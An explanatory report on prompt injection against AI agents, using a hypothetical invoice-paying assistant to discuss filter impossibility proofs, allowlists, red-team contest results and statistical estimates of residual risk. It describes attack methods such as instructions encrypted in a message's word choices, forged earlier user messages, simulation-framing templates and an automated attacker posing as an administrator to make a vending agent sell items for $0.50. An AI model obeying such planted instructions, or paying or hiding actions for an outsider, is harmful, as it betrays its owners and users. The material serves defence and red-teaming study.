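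The attacker then uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction, and hides both the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the word choices of an ordinary message. For instance, the choice between opening with "Hello" and opening with "Dear" can carry one bit. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that has to finish in much less time than the puzzle takes to solve cannot distinguish the message from an innocent one. This assumes that there is no faster way to solve the puzzle, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that the filter cannot look inside the model.

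Ball and colleagues had to design a model that behaves like this, and they concede that it may be contrived. An ordinary model does not search an invoice's greetings for encrypted orders. An attacker would first have to tell the accounts assistant to do so, and a filter could look for that instruction. Ball and colleagues reply that a flaw in Ethereum contracts also once seemed theoretical, but in 2016 a thief exploited it to steal over $60 million. A company could also buy a filter as powerful as its model, and this theorem does not cover such filters. Their other proofs do, but only for a model that cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key.

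There is also a proof that checking a model's outputs can be infeasible, even for a filter that runs longer than the model. The proof applies only where harm is hard to judge. For example, a business plan might discriminate against some customers in a way that is hard to spot. But software can easily check whether a $4,800 payment is going to an account the company knows.

Some filters rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that no such filter can have all three of these properties: it leaves safe prompts unchanged, it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, and it makes every prompt safe. Suppose prompts have a danger score from 0 to 1 and count as safe below 0.5. A filter with the first two properties leaves prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it must treat very similar prompts similarly,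 some prompt scoring exactly 0.5, which is not safe, must also pass unchanged.

The researchers verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematics, but the theorem has limited practical importance. A prompt exactly on the borderline may do little harm, and the researchers need further assumptions to show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through. The theorem also doesn't apply to filters that reject prompts outright, or to human review. For example, the accounts assistant's owner can send a doubtful email to a clerk, though this takes up the clerk's time.

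### Why SQL injection was easier to stop

Software developers have brought one injection attack under control without listing every form it can take. As David C recounts in his December 2025 article, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. After a decade of breaches, safer defaults made them rare. Parameterised queries protect a database without anyone having to recognise malicious input.

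He doesn't expect the current defences against prompt injection to become a similar cure. He thinks training models to favour their owner's instructions, marking outside text as data and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction between commands and data that the technology lacks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider. Developers can usually fix this in conventional software, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk in a language model. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the job may not suit a language model.

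Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove this expectation mathematically in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "pay" gets the same numbers whether the company or a stranger wrote it. Where the numbers for trusted and untrusted text overlap, no method can always tell from them who wrote the text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that training on a limited number of examples cannot guarantee the right response to every possible encoding of the same request.

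The argument is weakest for the model's later stages, where the model has combined each word with the surrounding text, including any labels that mark the source. The researchers assume the overlap at these stages and do not prove it. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models often mistook tool output for a user's words, which makes the assumption plausible for current models. The theorem also does not cover designs that process untrusted text separately, or systems in which software outside the model authorises each tool call. Pant and colleagues compare the situation to buffer overflows, in which data placed in a computer's memory runs as code. Containing buffer overflows took about three decades and changes to hardware, operating systems and programming languages.

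### How much risk remains

An attack that must exist in theory may still be rare in practice. Rice's theorem also rules out perfect virus detection, yet organisations still find imperfect scanners worth buying. If one of the accounts assistant's 400 daily emails were an attack, and one attack in 1,000 succeeded, the company would lose up to $5,000 about once every three years, which many businesses would accept.

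Most attackers are also far less capable than the ideal ones in the proofs. Nearly all the injections in the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues reused a small number of templates, and everyone who tried the public email challenge failed. A defence can work well against such attackers even if it is far from complete.

However, a low success rate holds only for the kind of attacker it was measured against. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send any messages. Their original emails got it to send one 0.67% of the time. A second model, which knew the assistant's standing instructions, then rewrote the emails in response to the assistant's behaviour. Each scenario allowed three series of up to 15 attempts, and the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from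 the assistant's user. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on three other models, between 63% and 93% of the time.

At that rate, the accounts assistant's owner would lose a payment almost every day if there were one attack a day. The company cannot count on attackers staying careless when one successful attack is worth $4,800.

### Listing what the agent may do

The company could instead list the payments it allows. Suppose a clerk has confirmed the bank accounts of 900 suppliers by phone, and the company sets its payment system to refuse payments to any other account. This is an enforced limit, a restriction that software outside the model applies regardless of the model's output. The list is complete in the sense that every possible account number is either on it or not, and the software can check this instantly. The system now blocks the $4,800 payment to the thief's account,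 whatever wording, language or cipher the invoice uses.

Omissions from the list of accounts also do less damage than omissions from a list of attacks. If the team leaves out a supplier, a genuine bill goes unpaid until somebody complains, whereas leaving out an attack may let a thief get paid.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage from listing what needs protection. A filter that searched each response for a fixed set of secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the comparison eventually failed. A plain text search would still miss a secret that the model had encoded, so the result doesn't guarantee protection against the transformations that Glukhov and colleagues describe. They suggest restricting a model to approved templates, such as a payment reminder with blanks for the sender, invoice number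 and due date. People could check every template in advance, but an assistant limited to them would be much less useful when something unusual came up.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proves a limit on what injections can leak from agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted content. The software around the agent permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than when the agent first reads such content. An injection, whatever its text says, then cannot leak anything that the plan would not have revealed anyway. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys outsiders. The proof, checked by the program Isabelle, assumes that each injection causes only one tool call and that secrets do not affect when the model obeys.

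The theorem covers leaks, so it would not rule out a payment to a thief if the payment revealed no information. It also does not apply to agents that choose each step as they go, as the accounts assistant does. The restriction can block useful work too, since an agent that loses its email tool when it opens the first invoice cannot write back to the supplier. As Dongol points out, software that refused every action would also satisfy the definition of security, so the owner has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

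Attackers can also misuse permitted actions. In the *Silent Egress* (2026) experiments, a list of approved web domains blocked every transfer to domains that clearly belonged to an outside attacker. But an attacker can take over an approved site, or find one that forwards requests elsewhere, as the Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak. The list of 900 accounts has a similar weakness if the payment system takes it from the supplier records, which the accounts assistant can edit. The company would have to keep the list somewhere the assistant cannot change it. Even then, a dishonest supplier on the list could send an inflated invoice for $4,800, and the payment system would pay it.

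## Red-teaming an agent

No matter how the accounts team limits payments, it still needs to know how easily a stranger could manipulate the assistant. The usual way to find out is red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system, or paying others to, to find its weaknesses. Testers plant text where an outsider could and see whether the agent does something harmful.

Some tests use static attacks, which are fixed in advance and not tailored to the defence being tested. Running a public collection of old injections against the accounts assistant would be a static test. A determined thief is more likely to use an adaptive attack, revising it repeatedly based on how the defended system responds.

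A red-team test mostly finds what its designers told the testers to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in thirteen ways, including the choice of target, the time allowed and the definition of harm. It concludes that coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery".

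### Designing the exercise

The accounts team can start from its threat model, which now has six entry points for outside text (including tool descriptions) and five exits for harm (the four risky tools and the screen). Pairing every entry with every exit gives 6 × 5 = 30 combinations. A scenario is a realistic job based on one of these combinations, with a definite target. For example, the agent might process a batch of invoices, one of which is written to get $4,800 paid to an unknown account.

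Test results can depend heavily on where an attack enters. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, but on 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and outside content. If the accounts team tested its assistant only through the chat window, it would get a reassuring figure but learn little about how the assistant handles attacks hidden in invoices.

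When a model refuses an obviously criminal target, the test doesn't show whether it recognised the crime or resisted a stranger's instructions. A model that refuses to pay a thief because it recognises theft might still obey a stranger about something else. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by giving attackers random, mostly harmless targets. In one scenario, an agent books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make it record somebody's blood pressure. The accounts team could add a few targets of this kind, such as looking up an irrelevant purchase order, because harmless steps can combine into a harmful one.

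The team also has to decide what the attackers know. A former supplier may know what the company's purchase orders look like and who approves them, while a stranger may have only an email address. Testers find weaknesses faster if they are told more than most criminals know, but their success rate will then overstate the danger from an ordinary stranger.

The attackers' skill and budget matter just as much. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind attacked the company's Gemini 4 Argon model with its outside defences switched off. Their strongest automated attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. Three weaker attackers had little or no success in 150 tries. A report of no successful attacks may therefore reflect a weak attacker rather than a strong agent.

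Finally, the team needs a test for whether an attack succeeded. Software can check whether a payment went to the wrong account, but some outcomes are harder to classify. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) used two methods to score the same 14,560 runs of an agent. The rates of complete success were similar, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but the rate of partial compliance was 2.0% under one method and 7.3% under the other. The team should decide beforehand whether an attack counts as a success if the accounts assistant prepares a payment to a thief and then stops to ask a clerk.

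Even the wording of the testers' instructions can affect the result. Feffer and colleagues gave AI attackers different versions of real red-team instructions and ran 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named a risk either very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. There were also more successful attacks when the instructions included examples, and fewer when they defined the harm. The attacks were meant to get harmful answers out of models rather than hijack agents, so the accounts team shouldn't treat the findings as a guide to writing its own instructions. But the findings are a good reason to publish the instructions along with the results.

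### The Gray Swan contests

The largest public exercises of this kind are contests run by Gray Swan, a company that sells red-teaming. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model failed repeatedly. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

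A second contest, held in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan designed it with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

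Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools such as email, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the mailbox contains a marketing message that the participant can partly rewrite. The participant tries to make the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

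The participant could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to get the agent to take. After seeing the agent's response, the participant could revise the text and try again, or submit the attempt for judging. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it hid what had happened. An attack had to pass both checks to succeed.

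Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Persistent attackers still beat Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios outside the four-scenario pilot, and they beat Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Success rates depended more on which company had trained the model than on its score on a difficult science test.

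All these rates depend on what the researchers counted. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. The secrecy requirement also lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also met the secrecy requirement. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) also found that the attacks that worked most often were not always the ones that stayed hidden most often. For the accounts assistant, $4,800 sent to a thief may be gone even if the assistant openly mentions the payment, so its owner should care more about the rate of harmful actions, hidden or not, such as the 16%.

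For the same reasons, the fall from 27.1% in the first contest to 3.2% in the second is not a reliable measure of progress. The first contest counted sessions instead of individual attempts, did not require secrecy, and used different models and scenarios. Even the same model can score very differently on different tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. Against the model that scored 0.5% in the contest, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100.

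### A steady supply of successes

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the total number of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts. The plot was close to a straight line for every model. It did not flatten, as it might have if participants had used up a model's weaknesses, or steepen, as it might have if they had learned from earlier attempts. For Opus 4.5, about one attempt in 200 succeeded, both early and late in the contest.

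In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026) writes that the graph shows no sign of a plateau and that more effort always produces more successes. That is a fair description, but the graph counts successes, not new kinds of attack. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who found a working template could change a few words and succeed again.

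Suppose one tester finds 60 different ways to make the accounts assistant pay a thief, and another finds one way and rewords it 60 times. If both succeed at the same steady pace, graphs of their successes over time will look identical. The company might stop all of the second tester's attacks with one change, but most of the first tester's would still work.

A straight line can include a lot of repetition. In the contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 1,670 times in 37 scenarios, so more than 1,600 of those successes came in scenarios where somebody had already beaten it. Some may have used new methods, but the line doesn't show how many. For several models the line also became steeper for a while, and the researchers think this may have happened when participants found an effective approach and reused it.

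A team that wants to know whether it is running out of new weaknesses to find should group its successful attacks by method and plot the number of groups rather than the number of successes. Grouping takes judgement, but the number of groups can level off while the number of successes keeps rising.

### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did fairly well against other weak models, though. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the earlier contest.

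This is probably because training teaches stronger models to ignore simple tricks. An attack that relies on such a trick may work only on weaker models, whereas one that works despite the training meets less resistance from a weaker model. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on strong models exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions. They also warn that participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, which may have exaggerated the effect.

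A company may test on a cheaper, weaker model to save money. If the accounts assistant itself runs on a strong model, attacks found this way will probably fail against it, and the company may wrongly conclude that it is safe. If the company later moves the assistant to a weaker model, it should expect many of the attacks that worked on the old model to work on the new one, along with others that failed before.

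The researchers also looked for groups of nearly identical successful attacks and found five templates that each worked in at least three scenarios. The most widely effective one, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five templates each came from a single participant. If the person who submitted the simulation template had not entered, the contest might have missed it, and nothing in the report would have shown that an attack was missing.

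A separate contest run by the cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, also found that similar tricks work in very different businesses. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* compares two attacks that took the same form but used different wording. One got a fake executive approval past an expense-approving agent, and the other made a supply agent order 50 times too much. The accounts team should therefore borrow attacks from tests of coding and shopping agents as well as from tests of other finance agents.

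### Human and automated attackers

Gray Swan has repeated its contest five times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Human attackers now seem to have less success against the newest models, and Kurakin and colleagues describe human red-teaming in the contest as close to saturation. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of the attacks collected from the contest.

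But those are reruns of attacks that people wrote for other models, and a new attacker may do better. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against many models that were learning to resist it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the 2025 contest's collection, after they corrected one scoring mistake. GPT-Red, which could try an attack and revise it, still succeeded a little under 4% of the time in the same scenarios.

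GPT-Red also did much better than the human participants against GPT-5.1, one of the models in the contest. OpenAI then tried it on a real business, an office vending machine run by an agent that talks to customers over a messaging service. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then pretended to be a trusted administrator and persuaded the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel somebody else's order. The accounts team could likewise let an automated attacker practise on a copy of the assistant connected to a fake payment system.

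Programs can also repeat the exercise whenever the company changes a tool or a model, and apply what they learn in one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues used 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. When the agents started with no saved methods and never saved any, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacks in 35% of scenarios. When they saved each method that worked and reused it later, the model resisted in 5%.

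But an automated attacker usually works within the scenario it receives. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. Early versions trained against a single defender also often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders. It seems sensible to have programs attack the 30 known combinations thoroughly and to pay people to look for others.

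### What the contest left untested

The contest could test only 30 combinations of entry point and target action, because each scenario fixed both. In the scenario with the marketing message, participants tried to make the assistant hide an email about a deadline. The contest didn't test whether the same message could make the assistant forward the whole mailbox, or whether a poisoned tool description could make it hide the email. A scenario like this would have exposed the shared cache in the attack on Cline only if the designer had already thought of the cache.

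Coverage of techniques was also limited, because the researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies based on what participants submitted, and that list cannot include a strategy nobody tried. The strategies that worked best also differed between coding agents and agents using other tools, so knowing what works on one kind of agent is little help in choosing what to try on another. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a commentary by CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the results, lists several unsolved problems, including how to cover the enormous range of possible attacks in ordinary language.

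Participants' effort was very uneven. The 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, an average of nearly 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. Participants could also choose which scenarios to attack, so a scenario with no successes may have attracted little interest. The incentive was modest, since the prize fund equalled about eight of the $4,800 invoices that a thief might send to the accounts assistant.

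The contest made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked companies to turn off any filters around their models. Such filters can make attacks much less likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of a later model, Opus 4.8, an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them.

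For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. A real thief could send a harmless invoice, read the reply and then write again. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested models with both single messages and longer exchanges, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. An assistant that does well in a contest like Gray Swan's could still be vulnerable to an attacker who sends several messages.

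The researchers also normally judged each attack only once, and when they later reran the saved successful attacks on the same models, a large share failed. An attack that works half the time is still useful to a thief who can send ten invoices, but a tester who tries it once has an even chance of dismissing it. With four tries, that chance falls to one in 16.

### Reading a red-team report

Suppose an outside firm tests the accounts assistant for two weeks and reports six successes in 1,200 attempts, a rate of 0.5%. Before deciding whether this is good news, the owner should ask:

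- **Which entries and exits did the testers try?** They made 1,000 attempts to obtain a payment through an invoice attachment and 200 to obtain customer records through an email. That covers two of the 30 combinations. Nobody tried the comments field that suppliers can fill in, and more attempts with invoices would not make up for that.
- **What counted as a success?** The firm counted only payments that the assistant failed to mention in its summary. In nine other cases it paid the thief and said so. The company would have lost the money in all 15, so the rate for theft by invoice is 1.5%.
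- **How many kinds of attack succeeded?** Five of the six successes used the same template with different names and amounts, so the firm found two kinds. It should sort the other nine payments in the same way, since one of them may be a third.
- **Who were the attackers, and what did they know?** Two people worked with an automated attacker that had 20 tries per scenario. They knew the assistant's tools but not the names of its suppliers. A former supplier would know more, and a criminal might be willing to make more than 20 tries.
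- **Could they revise their attacks?** They did so with the invoices, but the 200 emails came from a public collection, and none worked. The assistant evidently resists old attacks by email, and the firm has not tested it against new ones.
- **Did they run each attack more than once?** They did not. The owner should ask them to repeat the successes and the most promising failures at least ten times each.
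- **Did they test the system the company actually uses?** The firm used the right model but switched off the company's email filter, which may have made the assistant look weaker than it is. If the company has since changed to a cheaper model, the real assistant could be weaker than the report suggests.
- **If a result is zero, what is it zero of?** The Decoder reports that attackers had no success against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that they succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts in a broader Gray Swan test. The accounts assistant's zero comes from 200 old emails with one target, and even for emails of that kind, 200 failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 1%.

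## Estimating what red-teaming missed

The outside firm sent the accounts assistant 200 old attack emails, and none of them worked. The owner now wants to know how often such emails might still work, how much a thief gains by trying repeatedly, and how many kinds of attack the firm never found. Statisticians have standard calculations for these problems, and a newer method uses attacks that nearly worked. All of these methods treat the tests as a sample of future attacks, so their estimates are less reliable if future attacks differ from the tests.

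### When no attack succeeds

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the outcome of one attempt does not affect the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. An agent that falls for 1% of attacks would therefore have a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of resisting 300 in a row. If all 300 attempts fail, testers can rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

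The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up.) For the 200 old emails, the bound is 1.5%. The true rate could be far lower or even zero, so the bound is not a best guess.

The rule is most useful before a test, when the owner can use it to calculate how many attempts are needed. Suppose the owner expects one serious attack a day and would accept about one theft in ten years. The success rate then has to be below 1 in 3,650, and showing this takes about 11,000 attempts without a success. At the firm's pace of 1,200 attempts in two weeks, that would take more than four months. A single success would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

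Independence is hard to achieve. If the 300 attempts were really ten templates, each reworded 30 times, and the rewordings of a template tend to succeed or fail together, the team has something closer to ten observations than 300. With ten, the bound is 26% instead of 1%. (The shortcut is inaccurate for so few attempts, so this figure uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).)

A bound can also be badly wrong because the attacker changes. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, while the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests, reports a success rate of 0.0% for both one attempt and 200 attempts when the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. The card's percentages are consistent with 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's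 later tests. That would mean 2,800 failed attempts and a bound of about 0.1%.

Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the stronger attacker, given one attempt, succeeded 28.0% of the time against the same Opus 4.5 in the same mode, about 260 times the bound. Counting each scenario as a single observation would not have helped much. Fourteen unbroken scenarios give a bound of 19% on the share that the attacker can break, and the stronger attacker broke 78.6%. The bound reasonably described how the model fared against the old attacker, but it did not apply to the new one.

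### When an attacker can keep trying

A thief needs only one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. In the firm's test, the accounts assistant paid 1.5% of the malicious invoices. By this formula, a thief who sends ten of them has a 14% chance of getting paid, and one who sends 46 has a 50% chance.

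Some developers publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, so readers can check the formula against them. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks that people devised for 28 scenarios. The Opus 4.6 card covers the stronger Shade attacker, and the test of Opus 4.5 reported by The Decoder gives two more data points.

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
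|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too high a success rate every time. For Opus 5 the gap is small, but rounding does not explain it, because any single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2% predicts at least 2.2% after 15 attempts. For Opus 4.6, chance cannot explain the gap. The measured 78.6% is 11 scenarios out of 14, so all 200 attempts failed in the other three. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, the probability of 200 failures in a given scenario would be about 1 in 10^17.

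### Easy and hard scenarios

The formula goes wrong because it applies one average rate to scenarios whose rates differ. Suppose the accounts team tests ten jobs. An attack works 10% of the time on one of them and never on the other nine. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts on each job will break 63% of the jobs. But the attacker will almost certainly break only the weak job, which is 10% of them.

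Real scenarios are rarely so extreme, but any variation in their difficulty bends the curve in the same direction. Attackers break the easy scenarios early. Later successes against those scenarios break nothing new, and most of the remaining scenarios are hard. The curve therefore rises more slowly than one would predict from the average rate, and it may level off below 100%.

The Opus 5 card shows this clustering directly, because it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios they broke. In the graphical interface, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have been broken. Shade broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios, compared with the 27 expected if all were equally vulnerable. In a browser test, attacks by professional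 red-teamers broke 11 of 129 scenarios, compared with about 41 expected on the same assumption.

An average success rate can overstate how many jobs a persistent attacker can break and understate the danger to the weakest one. A thief who picks the weak job out of the ten has a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 attempts, but the average rate suggests 20%. In the Opus 5 test, attacks succeeded in only one scenario, where they worked on about 7.5% of attempts, roughly 14 times the overall rate. The accounts team should therefore ask for the results for each scenario.

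Attempts can also affect one another. An adaptive attacker learns from its failures, which raises the curve, while uneven scenarios lower it. If the two effects roughly cancel, the attempts will look independent when they are not. Anthropic also points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely outside the laboratory, where a clerk might well become suspicious before the forty-sixth invoice.

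### Kinds of attack nobody has found yet

Suppose a longer test of the accounts assistant produces 200 successful attacks, which the team sorts into 50 kinds. Twenty of those kinds appear only once. The team can estimate the chance that the next success will be of a new kind with the Good-Turing method, which divides the number of kinds that appeared once by the number of successes. This gives 20/200, or 10%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

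The estimate works because each of the 200 successes can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 199. The 20 one-off successes have no match among the others, so 20 of the 200 would have been discoveries. Algebra gives the same result. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all successes, the chance that it appears exactly once among n is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over every kind gives the expected number of one-off successes. Dividing by n then gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the chance that a new success belongs to a kind missing from n − 1 others.

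The estimate assumes that the successes are independent draws from one unchanging mixture of kinds. Even if this assumption holds, small samples give weak guarantees. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to facts that rarely appear in training data, quotes a formula for the limit on the error. At 95% confidence, the limit is 36 percentage points with 200 successes and 3.6 points with 20,000. The formula holds for every possible mixture, so typical errors are smaller, but a difference between 10% and 8% still means little. The firm's original six successes, five of one kind and one of another, are far too few for a useful estimate.

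In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this approach from ecology to software testing. An ecologist's sample of rain forest insects will miss many rare species, but the rare species it does include can be used to estimate how much is missing. Böhme treated a program's inputs as the insects and its behaviours as the species. He tested the idea with a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates huge numbers of test inputs, which he ran on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing went on, even though the fuzzer used past results to choose new inputs, which breaks the assumption that samples are independent.

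The 10% is a share of future successes, so we can't tell from it how many methods remain. It could come from 20 methods that each account for 0.5% of successes, or from thousands of much rarer ones.

The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its attacks. It is 100% if every change of wording counts as a new kind, because all 200 successes are then one-offs, and 0% if all 200 count as "prompt injection". It would be sensible for the accounts team to count two attacks as the same kind if the same fix would stop both, and to settle on this rule before looking at the results.

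Testers also tend to reuse a template that works, which adds successes without adding one-offs and makes the estimate too low. The team can avoid some of this by counting testers instead of successes. If eight people took part and 24 of the 50 kinds came from only one person each, a ninth person of similar skill would find about 24/8 = 3 new kinds. This seems a better measure for red-teaming because it does not change when one person resubmits the same template.

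The method can also help when no attack succeeds. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if testing has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose one. An error would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. Suppose the accounts assistant resists 1,000 attacks by, for example, ignoring the text, flagging the invoice or asking a clerk, and four of its reactions occur only once. The estimated chance of a new reaction to the next attack is then 0.4%, so the chance of a wrongful payment is at most about 0.4%. If every reaction had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which is too optimistic, and the team should go back to the rule of three.

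### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats all failures alike, but some failed attacks come much closer to succeeding than others. A model's output varies from run to run, so an email that fails today might succeed once in every 1,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences in likelihood to predict what will happen when a model receives far more prompts than anyone tested.

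Jones and colleagues first measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour, and then look only at the highest values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample, predicts that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. They assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, −log Q(n) then shrinks in proportion to a power of n. This relationship is a straight line on suitable axes, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it.

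For example, suppose the accounts team tests 1,000 emails. The tenth strongest works once in 10,000 runs, or 10^−4, and the strongest works once in 1,000, or 10^−3. The tenth strongest of 1,000 stands for the best email in 100, so a tenfold increase in the number of emails has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, which is a quarter. Another tenfold increase takes a quarter off again, leaving 2.25, and a further one leaves about 1.69. The team would therefore expect the best of 10,000 emails to work about 0.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 2%, although it might have seen no successes at all on running each of its 1,000 emails once. (The real method uses all ten of the highest values, because two points are too few for a reliable line.)

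Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the score of the strongest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. The simpler method would therefore give developers false confidence more often.

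They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 63% chance that at least one will.

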